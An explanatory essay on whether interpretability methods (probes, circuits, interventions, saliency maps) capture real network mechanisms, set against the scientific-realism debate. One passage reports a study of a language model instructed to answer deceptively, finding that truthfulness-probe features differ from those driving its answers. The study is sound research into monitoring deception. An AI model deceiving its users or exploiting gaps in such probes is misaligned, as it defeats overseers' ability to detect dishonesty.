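# Do interpretability methods reveal the real mechanisms of neural networks? Realism, pessimism and progress

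## What interpretability methods claim to find inside a network

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and why it produces the outputs it does. Engineers choose a network's architecture, its training data and the procedure that adjusts it, but the procedure sets the network's millions or billions of parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to explain the internal computation. Its practitioners have proposed several kinds of unit for describing that computation, and they still disagree about whether any of them matches what a network does.

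### The parts of a network

A neural network is a calculation in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and produces a new list. A neuron is the unit that produces one of these numbers. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 4 outputs 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and the output is 0.

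The weights stay fixed after training, but the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every input. A layer of 1,000 neurons produces 1,000 activations at a time, and researchers treat that list as a vector, an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Most of what follows is about directions in such spaces.

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. After three layers, if one ignores some rescaling, the total at a given token is

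h₃ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + (a₃ + m₃)

Here h₀ is the embedding, each a is the output of an attention layer, and each m is the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, which consists of neurons like the one above and processes each token position separately. An attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and only these heads move information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds a transformed version of the result to the current token's stream. Because the embedding and all these outputs are added together, a researcher can split the final vector into one contribution from the embedding and one from each head and each MLP block.

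### Why a fully visible calculation still needs explaining

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they describe the central difficulty as "not opacity, but complexity". They are writing about how networks learn, but the same holds for a network after training. A record of every multiplication behind one answer would be correct and complete, but almost useless for understanding why the network gave that answer or predicting what it would do with a different question.

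Elhage and colleagues compare the task to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison is good except that the compiled program had original source code for the reconstruction to match, whereas nobody wrote source code for the network. It is an open question whether the network has a single readable version to recover.

Another difficulty is that the same computation can be written in many equivalent ways. Rotating all the vectors in the residual stream, and adjusting the matrices that act on them to match, leaves the network's outputs exactly the same. The 57th number in the stream therefore has no special significance, and the axes exist only because a computer has to store the vector somehow. Inside an MLP block, the vectors can't be freely rotated in this way because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so an individual neuron is at least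 a candidate for a meaningful part.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers, and that the field has yet to work out how to carve a network "at its joints". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects to the metaphor. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and the paper argues that a decomposition of a network should be judged by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control. The two papers agree on the arithmetic a network performs but disagree about whether one higher-level description of it is the correct one.

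### Features, probes, circuits and interventions

Four terms recur in nearly every such description.

A *feature* is a property that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with three neurons, in which text about cats produces average activations of (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from zero to that point is then a candidate "cat direction". The word "feature" sometimes refers to the thing in the network (the arrow) and sometimes to what it represents (cats). Williams and colleagues use a distinction from the philosophy of mind to separate the two, calling the first the vehicle and the second the content. The distinction is useful because a researcher can identify the vehicle correctly but be wrong about what it represents.

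A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. A probe that uses the cat direction as its weights gives the activations (1.6, 0.5, 0.7) a score of 1.6·0.8 + 0.5·0 + 0.7·0.35, or about 1.5. It gives (0.1, 0.9, 0) a score of 0.08. The probe can detect cats by checking whether a score is above a threshold between these two.

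A *circuit* is a set of parts and the connections between them that together carry out some task. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced one in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Over several layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and both feed into neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way.

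An *intervention* changes an activation while the network runs, so that a researcher can see the effect on the output. The two main forms are removal and replacement.

Removal, or ablation, deletes a neuron, a head or a direction. If a feature with direction d is active at strength f, the experimenter replaces the activation vector h with h − f·d and runs the rest of the network. In the toy case, (1.6, 0.5, 0.7) contains the cat direction at strength 2, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.5, 0). Setting a part to zero may give later layers a value that never occurred in training, and the output may then change simply because the network is malfunctioning. Some experimenters therefore insert the part's average value.

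Replacement, or activation patching, needs two inputs that differ in one respect. For example, a language model might have to continue "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". The experimenter runs both and stores the activations, then reruns the singular sentence with one of its vectors replaced by the corresponding vector from the plural run. If the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" was +3 in the plural run, −2 in the singular run and +2 in the patched run, then replacing that one vector closed 4 points of the 5-point gap, or 80%. This is a cleaner experiment than removal because the network itself produced the inserted vector.

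### Four claims of rising strength

The keys example also helps distinguish four things a researcher might mean by saying that a model "represents" whether a subject is plural.

1. *Presence.* The activations contain the information. Someone who sees only the vector at the word "cabinet" can tell whether the subject was "key" or "keys".
2. *Use.* The network's output depends on that information. Change it, and "are" becomes "is".
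3. *Role.* A particular part carries out a particular step. One attention head, say, copies the number of the subject from "keys" to the position where the verb comes next.
4. *Algorithm.* The network finds the subject, copies its number forward and picks the matching verb form, and that is how it gets the verb right in general.

Each claim in the list presupposes the ones above it but does not follow from them. Probes provide evidence about presence, interventions provide evidence about use, and well-designed interventions also provide evidence about role. A claim about the algorithm needs all of this evidence, plus some reason to think that nothing important is missing.

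Much confusion in the literature comes from conflating these claims, and inconsistent definitions of "feature" add to it. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, and a meaningful feature as one that responds to a property a person can articulate. A direction could meet that definition without affecting the output. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. So in one paper "we found a feature for X" may mean that the feature is present in the network, and in another that the network uses it.

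### How information can be present and unused

A network with two neurons can show how the first two claims differ. Suppose it scores photographs for the presence of boats. Neuron A outputs 1 if the photograph shows a hull, neuron B outputs 1 if it shows water, and the network's output is 2·A + 0·B. In the available photographs, hulls and water always occur together.

| Photograph | A (hull) | B (water) | Output | Output with B removed | Output with A removed |
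|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull and water | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that reads neuron B detects water with perfect accuracy, so the information is present, but the network does not use it, because removing B never changes the output.

On these photographs A and B always agree, so a probe for water scores just as well if it reads A. A researcher whose "water probe" happened to read A would remove that neuron, see the output fall from 2 to 0, and conclude that the network relies on water. The intervention would be sound, but the researcher would have mislabeled a neuron that detects hulls. Only a photograph that breaks the pairing, with water and no hull, would expose the mistake, because there A is 0, B is 1, and the output is 0.

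Real networks behave like this too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task, and another on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then used a probe to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would score 50%. For one type of model, the probe scored 82.79% on the past-tense version and 82.93% on the ordinary one. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the same type of model started from random word vectors, accuracy dropped to about 63% but was still nearly equal in the two versions.

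They also built an artificial task in which the model compared only the first letters of two strings, and they inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller models retained less information about it.

Ravichander and colleagues studied older architectures and left transformers to later work, but there is good reason to expect the same of transformers. As Elhage and colleagues note, information that enters the residual stream stays until some later layer deletes it. A transformer therefore carries a lot of information that it may never need, and a probe can pick up any of it. A powerful enough probe can even work out a property that the network itself cannot extract. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the success of a probe of unlimited complexity does not guarantee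 that the property is used "or even usable" in later computation.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that matter to a truthfulness probe also drive a language model's answers. They studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary) to break the probe into component features, then ranked the features by their importance to the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top hundred features in the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe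 flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still gave well-formed answers throughout, which suggests that the flips were not just a malfunction.

This small preprint covers one model and one task. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, because the gap shrank to 12.2% versus 8.5% when the team chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other.

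### From use to algorithm

If altering part of a network changes its output, that does not by itself establish what the part was doing. Cutting a radio's power cord silences it, for example, although the cord only supplies power. Removing a part that matters may also change nothing because other parts compensate, which researchers call the Hydra effect. And a part that does carry out a step may be one of several that do. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an experiment can confirm that an MLP block that retrieves facts about Paris matters without finding the other pathways that contribute to the same answer.

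The work on curve detectors in *Zoom In* illustrates what it takes to support every claim on the list. Curve detectors are neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines at particular orientations. Olah and colleagues first checked this response with photographs, artificial curves and rotated images. They then found that detectors for circles and spirals in later layers use the curve detectors in the way one would expect. They also read the weights from earlier layers and found a pattern that assembles a long curve from short tangent pieces. Finally, they set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following their own description, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

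That last test is demanding, because a vague or mistaken description would not have produced working weights. But it does not prove that the description is complete. Olah and colleagues acknowledge many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and they do not rule out that some rare and quite different image also activates the neurons. Curves are also a favourable case, since people already know what a curve is and could guess how to detect one.

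### The order in which the methods appeared

Researchers were studying the internal representations of small networks by the 1980s. Modern work began around 2014, with methods that highlight the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive and visualisations of what individual units respond to. Probes spread through language research from about 2015 and were popular until 2019. Olah and colleagues set out the circuits programme for image models in 2020, Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to small transformers the following year, and work on circuits in working language models came soon after. Sparse autoencoders followed in 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers were using them to extract features from models with billions of parameters. By 2025 researchers were using related techniques to trace how features feed into one another as a model answers a single prompt. Older methods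 remain in use, and Barez and colleagues still count probes among the field's most widely used tools.

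## Realism, anti-realism and the argument from discarded theories

Chemists, physicists and physiologists have often built successful explanations around things that later scientists decided did not exist. Philosophers of science have long argued about what that record implies for current theories. The same question arises for interpretability, whose units of explanation have changed several times in about a decade.

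### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can directly observe, such as electrons. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for it in 1975, writing that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". For example, quantum electrodynamics predicts the magnetic moment of the electron to better than one part in a billion. We would expect such accuracy if the theory is roughly right about electrons, but it would be an astonishing coincidence if nothing like them existed.

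This argument is an inference to the best explanation, which concludes that a hypothesis is probably true because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Everyone in the debate agrees that science predicts well, but they disagree about whether it does so because its theories are true about hidden things.

### Laudan's reply

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, tested the argument against history. He thought this fair because Putnam and others had presented realism as an empirical hypothesis about science. He attributed several claims to them: theories in mature sciences are approximately true and get closer to the truth; their central terms refer, meaning that a word like "electron" names something that exists; and new theories preserve the laws and entities of the ones they replace. He counted a theory as successful if it worked well in a variety of explanations,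 led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope.

He began by separating reference from success. A theory can be about real things and still fail, or succeed even though the thing it describes does not exist. Eighteenth-century chemists had an atomic theory, and most of them abandoned it because it did so badly. Nineteenth-century physicists held that light travels through a medium called the ether, as sound travels through air. Physicists now hold that there is no ether, but ether theories explained reflection, refraction and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's version also led to the surprising prediction of a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a circular disc, which experimenters then found.

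A realist could claim, more weakly, that only some of a successful theory's terms refer. Laudan thought this conceded too much, because if the evidence supports only parts of a theory, nobody can assume that it supports the deepest parts, and scientists lose their reason to carry the old entities over into new theories.

He also did not think the phrase "approximately true" would help, since no realist had defined it well enough to show that approximately true theories would predict well. If it means that a theory implies more truths than falsehoods, every consequence tested so far could still be false. Whatever the phrase means, a theory built around something that does not exist cannot be approximately true. If there were no genes, for example, no genetic theory would be close to the truth.

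With that condition in place, Laudan listed twelve theories that had once been successful but whose central terms, by current lights, refer to nothing:

- in astronomy and mechanics, the crystalline spheres and circular inertia;
- in chemistry and the study of heat, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly release), caloric (a fluid of heat) and the vibratory theory of heat;
- in electricity and optics, the effluvial theory of static electricity, the electromagnetic ether and the optical ether;
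- in medicine and biology, the four humours, vital forces and spontaneous generation;
- in geology, catastrophism with its universal flood.

Laudan guessed, without counting cases, that for every highly successful past theory whose terms still seem to refer, one could find half a dozen whose terms do not.

Finally, he argues that new theories do not always keep the laws of the theories they replace. Some laws of classical mechanics survive as limiting cases of relativity, because the two theories nearly agree at low speeds. But classical physics also included laws about the density and compressibility of the ether. A theory without an ether cannot assign values to those quantities, so these laws do not survive even as approximations.

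### Does the list mix good science with bad?

Humoral medicine, which blamed illness on an imbalance of bodily fluids, was far less precise than nineteenth-century optics. Realists have therefore replied that their claim covers only mature sciences. Laudan objected that they generally define a mature science as one whose theories preserve their predecessors, which makes the claim true by definition. He added that Putnam himself counted physics as mature if any science is, and that the ether theories were part of physics.

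Realists have a stronger position if they set a stricter standard for success. If a successful theory must predict something new that its creators did not build into it, the theories of the humours and the crystalline spheres plausibly no longer qualify. The optical ether theory still does, because it predicted the bright spot. Defenders of Laudan's argument also doubt that a stricter standard would separate past theories from present ones. As Stanford (2003) describes their position, the two differ only in degree on whatever kind of success a realist picks.

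### The base-rate objection

Philosophers call the argument from Laudan's list the pessimistic induction, and it has a weaker and a stronger version. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, reads Laudan's 1981 paper as making the weaker one. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that success is a reliable sign of truth. Most current successful theories are then true, and most past theories are false because they conflict with current ones. But many of those past theories were successful too, so success is not a reliable sign of truth. This removes a reason to believe current theories without implying that they are false. The stronger version concludes that they probably are false. Lyons points out in *Scientific Realism* that Laudan also endorsed this version, in works of 1977 and 1983.

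Lewis (2001) argued in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy* that the conclusion does not follow even if Laudan is right about the history. A test's reliability depends on how often it goes wrong for true theories and for false ones, not on what share of the successful theories are true. Suppose every true theory succeeds and so do 6% of false ones. Suppose also that past scientists proposed 10 true theories and 1,000 false ones, whereas present scientists have 500 of each.

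| | True theories | False theories | True and successful | False and successful | Share of successful theories that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Present | 500 | 500 | 500 | 30 | 94% |

The past row reproduces Laudan's six-to-one ratio, even though success is an equally good test of truth in both rows. A long list of successful but false theories may therefore only mean that true theories used to be rare.

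Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use the same arithmetic against the no-miracles argument as well. In their comparison with a medical test, if 1 person in 1,000 has a disease and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, about 51 people in 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Similarly, a realist who infers truth from success needs to know how common true theories are among the candidates, while a pessimist who judges current theories by past ones needs to know that true theories are no more common now than before. Neither has a way to find out, and a realist with independent grounds for thinking most current theories true would not need the no-miracles argument.

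Realists can answer that their argument was always an inference to the best explanation, not a statistical argument. But anti-realists doubt that this kind of inference is reliable for unobservable things, so the answer mostly persuades people who were already realists. *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* also concludes that reading the argument this way would limit its audience.

Saatsi replies to Lewis that nobody can say what belongs in the column of false theories. It might include every published proposal, or only those of eminent scientists. Adding 10,000 forgotten failures to the past row lowers the share of false theories that succeed from 6% to about 0.5%, without changing anything about the successful theories. His objection seems right, and it weakens any attempt by either side to settle the matter by counting.

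Marc Lange raised a separate problem, which Saatsi illustrates with a company board. The board has ten members and has had 240 changes of membership in ten years, but all the changes might have been in one seat. Similarly, most discarded theories might come from a few unstable areas of science. Saatsi answers that this does not defeat Laudan's argument, because the argument is not a prediction about which theories scientists will replace. The objection does succeed against anyone who infers from high turnover that a particular theory will soon be replaced.

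Magnus and Callender recommend giving up "wholesale" arguments, which cover all of mature science, in favour of "retail" arguments about particular things. Physicists came to accept atoms through evidence such as Jean Perrin's experiments of 1908, not through an argument that atomic theories usually turn out to be true. Retail arguments can still use statistics when someone can measure the base rates. For example, to identify the W particle, physicists had to know how often other processes would produce similar traces, which they could estimate from independently tested theories.

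### Rivals that fit the same evidence

A sequence begins 1, 2, 4. The next number is 8 if each number is double the last, but 7 if the gap grows by one each time. The evidence *underdetermines* the rule, which means that incompatible hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. Seeing the fourth number would let us choose between these two rules, but sometimes no observation could settle the matter. For example, Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the universe is at rest in absolute space or moving through it at a constant velocity.

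Some anti-realists argue that every theory has rivals of this kind, so evidence can never favour a theory's claims about unobservables. Magnus and Callender think the argument proves either too much or too little. If it relies on rivals that anyone could invent for any theory, it also undermines ordinary predictions, such as predicting the next number in a sequence. If it relies on serious rivals, someone has to produce them case by case, and they may have a lot in common. For example, several competing theories in quantum physics agree on a good deal about what exists.

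Kyle Stanford's later argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* lists as "Stanford's New Induction", concerns serious rival theories that nobody has thought of yet. Scientists often defend a theory by eliminating its competitors, but this leads to the truth only if the true theory is among the candidates. Stanford argues that past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that their own evidence supported just as well and that later scientists adopted. The history of optics suggests how this can happen, since physicists long debated whether light was a stream of particles or waves in a medium without considering a field that needs no medium. Stanford concludes that present scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

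This induction is about the limits of scientists' imagination, so it does not require an estimate of what share of theories are true. But it assumes that today's scientists are not much better than their predecessors at thinking of all the possible explanations, which realists dispute. It is also weak where the possible explanations are few enough to list.

### What realists have tried to keep

Many realists now defend only part of each theory, though they disagree about which part.

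*Structural realism* keeps the equations. John Worrall introduced it to the current debate in 1989 as a way to have "the best of both worlds", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*. His main case is the replacement of Fresnel's theory of light by James Clerk Maxwell's. Fresnel took light to be a vibration in an elastic solid ether, and he worked out how much of it a surface reflects. For light polarised at right angles to the plane in which the ray travels, the reflected amplitude divided by the incoming amplitude is, apart from its sign,

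sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

Here i is the angle of the incoming ray and r the angle of the refracted ray, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface. If such light strikes ordinary glass at 45°, r is about 28° and the ratio is about 0.30. The square of this ratio gives the share of the energy that is reflected, about 9%. Maxwell's theory yields the same equation and the same 9%, but "amplitude" now means the strength of an electromagnetic field instead of the motion of the ether. Worrall concludes that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

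Scientists may keep equations simply because they are useful. Stemeroff (2022), quoting the philosopher Stathis Psillos, writes that unless the surviving structure represents reality in some sense, its survival could be just "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Laudan had already written that preserving the mathematics alone might satisfy "closet positivists", whereas realists claimed to know what the world contains. The example is also a favourable one, because phlogiston chemistry left no comparable equations to carry over.

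*Entity realism* holds that we can believe in some unobservable entities without believing that our theories about them are true. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking argues that the electron stopped being hypothetical once physicists could use it systematically to manipulate other parts of nature. His slogan, "if you can spray them then they are real", comes from an experiment that changed the charge on a niobium sphere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence for a New Entity* explains that he worried this test was too easy because it used only the electron's charge. His stronger test is whether people can build new devices that use various well-understood properties of electrons to investigate something less certain. His main example is PEGGY II, an electron gun. Physicists used it to fire electrons of a chosen spin at deuterium to find out whether a weak nuclear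 interaction distinguishes left from right.

The difficulty for entity realism is saying what someone has manipulated. Ruyant, in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*, notes that entity realism presupposes a way of referring to an entity independently of theories about it. Eighteenth-century experimenters stored "electrical fluid" in Leyden jars, which were early capacitors, and discharged it through wires and people. They were certainly controlling something, but we can say either that they manipulated electrons and described them wrongly, or that the thing they described did not exist. To choose, an entity realist needs some account of what electrons are, and it is unclear how much of that account can be independent of theory.

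*Selective realism* is the view that we should believe the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Philip Kitcher distinguishes the parts that scientists use to derive predictions from the parts they don't use, and Psillos applies a similar idea to the caloric theory of heat. If a kilogram of water at 80°C is mixed with a kilogram at 20°C, the mixture settles at about 50°C. To predict this, one must assume that the hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains, but one need not assume that heat is a fluid. On this view, scientists who gave up caloric rejected only a part of the theory that hadn't contributed to its successes.

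Stanford calls selective realism's victories over the pessimistic induction "Pyrrhic". Realists can pick out the working parts of an old theory by looking at which ones science has kept, but nobody can do that yet for a current theory. Scientists who held the old theory may well have picked different parts. Laudan recalls Maxwell's remark that the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Selective realism can guide belief only if someone identifies a theory's working parts before the theory is discarded and those parts then survive.

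### Accepting a theory without believing all of it

Bas van Fraassen's *constructive empiricism* holds that science need only aim for empirical adequacy, not for truth about unobservable things. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, including things that nobody ever observes. A physicist who accepts a theory as empirically adequate can use electrons in every calculation and remain agnostic about whether they exist. Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, calls constructive empiricism the leading contemporary version of the view that science does not or should not seek truth.

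Van Fraassen also replies to the no-miracles argument. He argues that current theories predict well because scientists discard those that don't, much as surviving animals are suited to their surroundings because the others died out. Realists answer that this explains why scientists hold successful theories, but not why a given theory later predicts things that played no part in its selection.

Critics concentrate on the boundary between observable and unobservable. Van Fraassen counts something as observable if a person could perceive it unaided from a suitable position. The moons of Jupiter qualify because someone could travel there, but bacteria do not. It seems arbitrary to believe in what we see through a window but suspend judgment about what a microscope shows. Also, believing that a theory is right about every observable event, past and future, already goes far beyond the evidence.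 Van Fraassen can reply that a distinction can be vague and still be real, and that believing less carries less risk of error.

### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks in what sense something like a belief or a centre of gravity is real, given that nobody will find one by taking an object apart. He answers that a pattern in data is real if the data can be compressed, meaning that some description of the data is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has found that description.

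He illustrates this with frames of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows. The underlying pattern alternates blocks of ten black dots and ten white ones, and a program then adds noise. Without noise, one short rule describes the frame. If the program flips each dot with probability p, a description also has to record the exceptions, which takes about 900·H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

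| Dots flipped | Bits needed for the exceptions | Saving on 900 bits, before the cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

The pattern fades gradually, and at 50% it has gone completely.

Two people may describe the same frame differently, one using a simple rule with many exceptions and the other a complicated rule with few exceptions. Dennett accepts that both have found real patterns, and he sees no further fact that must make one description the correct one. Whether the data can be compressed does not depend on anyone's opinion, but the choice between two good compressions may depend on what someone wants to use them for.

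Compression alone would be a low standard, because any finite record contains accidental regularities. According to McAllister, Dennett also requires projectability, meaning that the pattern has to continue into new cases. Even a projectable pattern need not be a cause. Barometer readings help compress a weather record and predict storms, but they do not cause storms.

### What each position asks of a replacement

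The change from Fresnel's ether to the modern electromagnetic field comes out differently depending on the position.

| Position | Test for the new theory | The ether and the field |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent realism, Laudan's target | It preserves the old laws and entities, at least as a limiting case | Fails, because laws about the ether have no counterpart |
| Structural realism | It recovers the old equations, exactly or approximately | Passes for Fresnel's equations |
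| Entity realism | It still recognises the things that experimenters were using as tools | Does not apply, because nobody used the ether as a tool |
| Selective realism | It keeps the parts that produced the old successes | Disputed, because Maxwell rated the ether so highly |
| Constructive empiricism | It fits the observations that the old theory fitted, and preferably more | Passes |
| Dennett's patterns | It describes the data more briefly or with fewer exceptions, and continues to do so on new data | Passes, though Fresnel's account can remain a real pattern |

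Laudan points out that new theories sometimes fail to explain observations that the old ones predicted correctly, so fitting the old observations is a harder test than it may seem. His examples include statistical mechanics, which had yet to recover the irreversibility of thermodynamics as a genuine limiting case. He argues that if scientists had rejected every theory that did not contain its predecessor as a limiting case, they would have rejected both statistical mechanics and relativity.

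## Saliency maps and the test with randomised weights

A saliency map marks the pixels of a photograph to which a classifier's output is most sensitive. Saliency maps were the first modern interpretability method to become popular and the first to undergo a serious test of whether they describe the network at all.

### From a gradient to a picture

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with an easy case. If a network's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to any particular image I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

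S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient ∂S/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute rate across the three colour channels and displayed it as brightness. If the rates for a pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1, the pixel gets a brightness of 0.7.

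They expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had been trained only on image labels, not object positions. So the maps help to locate objects, but this doesn't show which parts of the image the network used to classify it.

Gradients can also miss features that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The paper proposes *integrated gradients*, a method that compares the input with a baseline, usually a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the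 input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. In the example, with a baseline of x = 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

*Guided backpropagation* instead changes the backward pass, replacing negative gradients with zero at each ReLU. The maps are sharper and more attractive, but they no longer show the network's gradient. Suppose a positive pixel value x feeds two ReLU neurons that each output x, and the score is three times one neuron minus three times the other. The score does not depend on x, so the true gradient is 3 − 3 = 0. Guided backpropagation replaces the −3 with zero and assigns the pixel a value of 3.

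### Randomising the network

The best of these methods is hard to identify because nobody has the correct map to compare their results with. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a butterfly, some of the highlighted pixels were on the leaf beneath it. The method could be wrong, or the network could really be using the leaf.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency methods without knowing the correct map. They took trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, and replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the top down, until nothing learned remained. At each stage they made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original map. In a separate test, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for its training images. That network reached more than 95%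 accuracy on those images but did no better than chance on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

They measured the similarity between maps using Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They calculated it with and without the signs of the attributions. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and compared the edges in the two maps.

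| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes substantially | Pass |
| GradCAM, a coarse map built from the last convolutional layer | The map changes | Pass |
| Integrated gradients; gradient multiplied by input | The outline of the object survives, but the signs are scrambled | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation; guided GradCAM | Almost no change | Fail |

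The results for the mixed cases depend heavily on the choice of measure. If one map gives three pixels +5, −4 and +1 and another gives them −5, +4 and −1, the maps are opposites, but ignoring the signs makes them identical. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the unsigned correlation stayed high and a person could still make out the bird in the picture. GradCAM also does not pass on every measure, since by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the guided methods did.

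Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which involves no network, and its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. They explained the resemblance using a network with a single 3×3 filter. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. The same ReLUs are active around every pixel in a uniform region, so the gradient is constant there and changes at edges, which makes the outline appear even when the filter is random. Multiplying the gradient by the input has a similar effect on images of white digits on black, because the product is zero outside the digit whatever the gradient is.

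### Why a map that hardly changes is uninformative

Everything a network learns is in its weights. Suppose one network diagnoses pneumonia from lung tissue and another from a hospital's watermark on the X-ray. If a method produces the same map for both, the map gives us no reason to think we have one rather than the other, however sensible it looks. The map may still reflect the image or the architecture, but it fails even the weakest standard for evidence about what the network learned.

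Passing the test proves much less. A method that returned random noise would change completely every time.

The argument is sound for a method whose maps never depend on the weights. But the experiments compared trained networks with random or mistrained ones on a few kinds of image, and critics have asked how far the results extend.

### Objections to the test

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied to an earlier workshop version. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, are black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline must give all of them zero. Shared zeros push the unsigned rank correlation towards 1. It exceeds 0.8 for two random positive lists even when only half the entries are shared zeros. On the non-black pixels alone, the correlation fell to about 0.4, as it would if the same digit were multiplied by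 two sets of random numbers, and it fell to zero when signs were kept. This is a good defence of integrated gradients against the charge that it ignores the weights, and the later paper's signed results agree with it. Sundararajan and Taly add that they have not shown the method to be trustworthy.

A method can also fail the test because of the images chosen. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map could reasonably highlight the digit for almost any network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built images with more than one object. In one experiment they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a particular group of classes. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves of the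 image for an untrained one. In another experiment, they gave the same image to two trained networks, one that named a digit and one that named a shape beside it, and the maps again differed as they should.

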